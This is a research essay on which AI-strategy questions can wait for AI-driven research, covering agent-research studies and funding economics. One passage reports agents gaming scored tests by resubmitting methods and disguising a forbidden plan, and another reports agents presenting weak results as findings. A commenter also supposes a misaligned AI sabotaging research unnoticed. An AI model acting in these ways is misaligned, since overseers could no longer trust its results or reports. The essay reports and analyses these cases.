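A sudden jump is unrealistic, and capacity would probably keep growing afterwards. But the example shows that a hundredfold increase in capacity doesn't immediately make earlier work a hundred times less valuable.

### Which questions can wait?

For problems that will arise late in the development of AI, the essay recommends assuming that a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to work on it now. Most areas contain both questions that can wait and questions to work on now.

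| Area | Can mostly wait | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for weaker AI that could be a step towards later ones |
| AI safety | Plans for superintelligence that assume it arrives in a world much like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
| Seizures of power | Defences against coups that only much stronger AI makes possible | Coups that are possible soon, and coalitions against later ones |
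| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | A limited look at what might happen |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI able to make deals will arrive before people want to offer them |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | Provisional protections, and choices that would be hard to reverse |

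The essay also gives priority to some broader questions, such as what AI will be able to do first, which checks on political power will stop working as AI spreads, and which uses of AI people should speed up. It favors doing conceptual work early, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can devise a good new one. Some conceptual problems may also take too many successive steps to be left until late.

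For questions that can wait, the essay still recommends a low-effort first attempt, in case the judgement that they can wait is wrong. One reader suggested that doing some of this work also teaches people what a good answer looks like, which makes the work easier to automate, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do. The same reader thought early research on AI welfare could stop bad norms from becoming permanent. That is a good reason to work on the norms now, but people can do so without settling the deeper questions first.

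### What if the AI help might not come?

Ord replied that the argument works if we know which topics will later receive more than a hundred times as much work as we could do now, but we usually don't. Suppose a topic has a 50% chance of receiving that much later work and a 50% chance of receiving little more. Work done on it today keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it keeps about half. If the chance of that much later work is 90%, today's work keeps about 11% on average.

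Ord doesn't think halving a topic's value should rule it out, because the best project of one kind is fairly often more than twice as good as the best of another. By the rule for dividing a budget, the topic should still get half as much total work as an equally important one without that risk, or a tenth as much if the risk is 90%. If researchers have 33 years of work to divide between two such topics, the doubtful one gets 11 years at half the work of the other, and 3 years at a tenth. Both amounts are more than the small first attempt in the essay.

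He wasn't sure how to relax his assumption that AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or hardly any. One way is to add a middle case, so that total work is equally likely to end up at 1, 10 or 100 times what people would have done without AI. Today's work would then keep 37% of its value on average, and 90% of that would come from the case where AI adds nothing.

Lizka's co-author agreed with Ord's arithmetic but thought a simple discount could mislead. People who work on a late problem in case AI help fails to come should plan for the worlds in which it fails, and ask how much they can achieve there. Those worlds probably turn out worse, but the co-author was unsure whether people have more or less leverage in them. In the 90% example, work that does five times as much good without AI help keeps about half its value, while work that does a fifth as much good keeps about 3%.

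Planning for those worlds also changes what people should produce. Someone studying how governments could share control of powerful AI might normally write a long theoretical report, but a short list of options and their main dangers may be more useful if she expects officials to decide without an AI adviser.

People can also make it more likely that AI help comes in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials would handle a problem well 90% of the time with good AI advice and 30% of the time without it, and that they have a 50% chance of getting it. Raising that chance by five percentage points makes them three points more likely overall to handle the problem well. Working on the problem directly would have to raise the 30% to 36% to match that. Ord agreed that making timely AI help more likely could be important.

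#### Can anyone be 90% sure?

The two also disagreed about how high the chance of AI help can reasonably be. Lizka's co-author thought it could easily exceed 90% for some questions. If technology advances extremely fast, some things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others, so AI could do a lot of thinking before the hardest ones become possible. Similarly, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the capacity to think about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone reached the moon. The co-author also expected people to build AI tools for strategy early, because the idea is obvious and many people will want them.

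Ord thought few questions would reach 90%, because the help can fail in several ways:

- People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools.
- They may need the analysis earlier than expected, because others take time to absorb new ideas.
- AI may become very good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual or philosophical work.

If each of these risks has an independent 5% chance of spoiling the help, the chance of success is only 86%. For a 90% chance of success, each risk has to be below about 3.5%. Confidence that high seems reasonable for the question of how to divide up galaxies, which people can leave until long after AI transforms research. It is much harder to justify for the question of how to make the first AI researchers trustworthy, because people need that answer before they can rely on those researchers' help.

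### Can AI systems finish research that people start?

Vladimir_Nesov argued in April 2025 that today's research could have a large effect on the research AI does later. The case for waiting depends on that effect being small. When AI systems begin to do alignment research, someone has to choose what they work on. If a line of research is already partly developed, people can ask the AI to continue it. Otherwise, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

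On this view, research that would take people decades to finish can be worth starting even if AI is only months away. Nesov was thinking mainly of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Work on interpreting or controlling present models is more likely to be useful soon, so the case for it depends less on this argument.

In the comments, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that early deadlines still make long-range research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from policy work and the safety of existing systems, and if the theory is wrong, it could entrench bad ideas in later AI research. He also suspected that researchers might like the argument because it justifies what they already do. He gave no calculation for the tenfold figure, but the concern about other uses of the time is strong. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished research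 can have some value, but it doesn't show that this value is greater than that of the alternatives.

Another reader of Vladimir_Nesov's post pointed out that AI systems will take up the research only if they are told to or choose to. If leading companies ignore a research direction, their AI systems may not work on it either, so researchers should work on making it credible. Researchers could also learn to supervise AI systems that do research, and delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort.

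These suggestions can conflict, because engineering work may be the easiest way to convince a company that an idea is worth pursuing. They also depend on trusting the AI. One commenter objected that the AI meant to help with the research will itself be misaligned, and could develop a good research agenda badly without anyone noticing.

### What could AI research agents do in 2026?

Two studies from 2026 got very different results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, teams of five AI agents looked for ways to reduce known faults in other models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the main question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to review the results.

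| | Anthropic's experiment | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise scores on tests for a known fault | Answer an open question and write a paper worth publishing |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Judge | Mostly automatic tests | Researchers who had spent months on the same question |
| Result | Beat the best human idea for all seven faults compared | Two clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 |

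#### When tests can measure success

To compare the agents with people, Anthropic collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck may explain part of their lead.

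The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The $4 does not include the cost of the hardware for training models or the work of building the tests.

The experiment also gives some evidence on Nesov's argument. In 30 runs, Anthropic gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from, and they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But all the agents had read a survey of earlier research. When Anthropic removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. In the main experiments, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy followed the same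 approach, which came from existing literature.

So published research seems to guide what AI agents try, even if one more suggestion adds little. But the test without the survey was a single run. Sycophancy is also well studied and has good tests, so the result may not apply to agent foundations, which has much less literature and no comparable way to score an answer.

People also had to watch for cheating. Anthropic's monitoring found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agents resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. In others, they copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods Anthropic reported came from these attempts, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection.

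#### When the question is open

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions much like those the original authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

The two agents each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus money for experiments, and used less than half of the $3,000, so money wasn't what held them back. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers weren't good enough and identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

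Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same problems. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because anonymous review has problems too. Two committees at a major AI conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions when they judged the same papers.

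These results support Ord's concern that AI could become good at engineering well before it can do conceptual work. Strategy research is much more like the open questions the agents failed to answer than the tests they passed. The results also fit METR's November estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic considerably, because agents can save researchers a lot of time while people still choose the questions and notice dead ends.

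The finding may not last, because results from the summer's models are weak evidence of what AI will do in 2028. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. People can already leave a lot of engineering to AI, so for now they have more reason to spend their own time choosing questions, building tests and judging results.

### Work that AI can't do at the last minute

A reader of *Which questions can’t we punt?* noted that strategy research is almost entirely thinking. Most other preparation also includes steps that take a fixed amount of time, however clever the people or machines doing them.

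Suppose a city wants to detect new viruses in its sewage. It needs two years for analysis and design, then three years to install the equipment, test it and agree with hospitals on how to respond. If AI makes the first stage a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over three years. If such AI arrives in 2031 and the deadline is 2033, the city will finish about a year late if it waits for the AI before starting.

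| Work | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical defences | Design and computer modelling | Construction, supply of materials and testing |
| Coalitions | Research and drafting | Meetings, bargaining and persuading members |
| Institutions | Proposed rules and staff training | Legislation, appointments and a record of good decisions |
| Trust | Finding and checking information | Seeing how someone behaves over several years |
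| Slow experiments | Analysing the results | Waiting for the results |

Coalitions may be especially worth building early because they can last into the period when AI does most of the research. According to the essay, some people probably won't start following AI advice on strategy as soon as it becomes good, so people who already trust one another could have a lot of influence then.

A comment on Nesov's post gives research on ageing as an example of slow experiments. Researchers have to follow the same people for years, and better AI can't recover measurements that nobody took. AI safety could have a similar problem. Anthropic's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training, but some faults may appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to study them. Safety could then improve more slowly than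 capability, even if AI does all the research.

When a project has fast and slow parts, people can start the slow ones before they have finished thinking. The city could install sensors at a few sites and begin talks with hospitals now, and let AI improve the analysis later. This risks putting some sensors in the wrong place, but it could save years.

### Should funders save money to pay for AI labour?

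MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving depends partly on being able to hire AI systems later. At 2026 prices, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of a human researcher or 250,000 hours of an AI agent. But AI agents are already available to hire, so a funder with a well-measured problem has no reason to wait for them. Saving helps only with work that AI can't do yet but will be able to do before the deadline.

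How likely AI labour must be to become available in time to justify saving for it depends on how much more research it would produce. At $4 an hour for AI labour and $150 for human labour, a funder can buy 37.5 times as many hours from AI. If doubling labour produces 23% more research, as in the earlier examples with a = 0.3, those hours produce about three times as much research. Ignoring investment returns, saving the whole budget is better than spending it on people now if there is more than about a 34% chance that AI can do the work in time and the funder can buy its labour.

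That chance must account for the possibility that the deadline comes first. With a five-year wait and Ord's 4.5% hazard rate, the chance that suitable AI is available if the deadline has not yet passed must be above about 42%. At the 14% hazard rate implied by Kokotajlo's March median, it must be above about 68%. The arrival of suitable AI and the deadline may also be linked, since AI that can do open-ended research could itself bring the deadline closer.

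At the 34% threshold, a funder who spends half on people now and half on AI later gets about 62% more expected research than one who spends everything on either, because returns diminish within each period. This assumes that the two kinds of research can be added together.

#### Does more money buy better answers?

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, 9 November 2026) describes a development that could make saved money more useful. Many AI models do better when they use more computing power on a task. Early reasoning models seem to have stopped improving at about the largest amount they had used per task in training. For example, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning wouldn't do better with a million. Tillman thinks some newer models keep improving well past that point, and that companies began to master this only in the past year.

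If he is right, a funder with a very large sum could buy a better answer to one hard question, as well as a larger number of ordinary answers. He expects this to work best where progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had money left that they could not use well, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have fixed their papers.

#### Checking the work and getting access

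People also need to check what the AI produces. Suppose every 100 hours of AI research needs one hour of human checking, and a field has 200 people who can each spend 1,500 hours a year on it. They can check 30 million hours of AI work a year, which costs $120 million at $4 an hour. If the price falls to 40 cents, the same work costs $12 million. Cheaper AI labour would therefore reduce the amount of money the field could use well, unless the field had also trained more checkers or made checking faster. A funder who plans to buy a lot of AI research later should pay for some of that training, and for better automatic checks, now.

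The funder may also be unable to buy the best AI. Commenters on Vladimir_Nesov's post disagreed about this. One thought outsiders would have access to nearly the best models because several companies have them and only one has to sell. Others replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or restrict their best models to large, vetted customers because of the danger of cyberattacks. If progress becomes much faster, a 90-day-old model could be far behind.

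One commenter suggested that an organisation should build a relationship with a company such as Anthropic in advance, so that it could get early access to the company's AI and share it with trusted safety researchers. A funder could support this now at little cost. A funder that waits until the AI is ready may lack the company's trust, even if it has the money.
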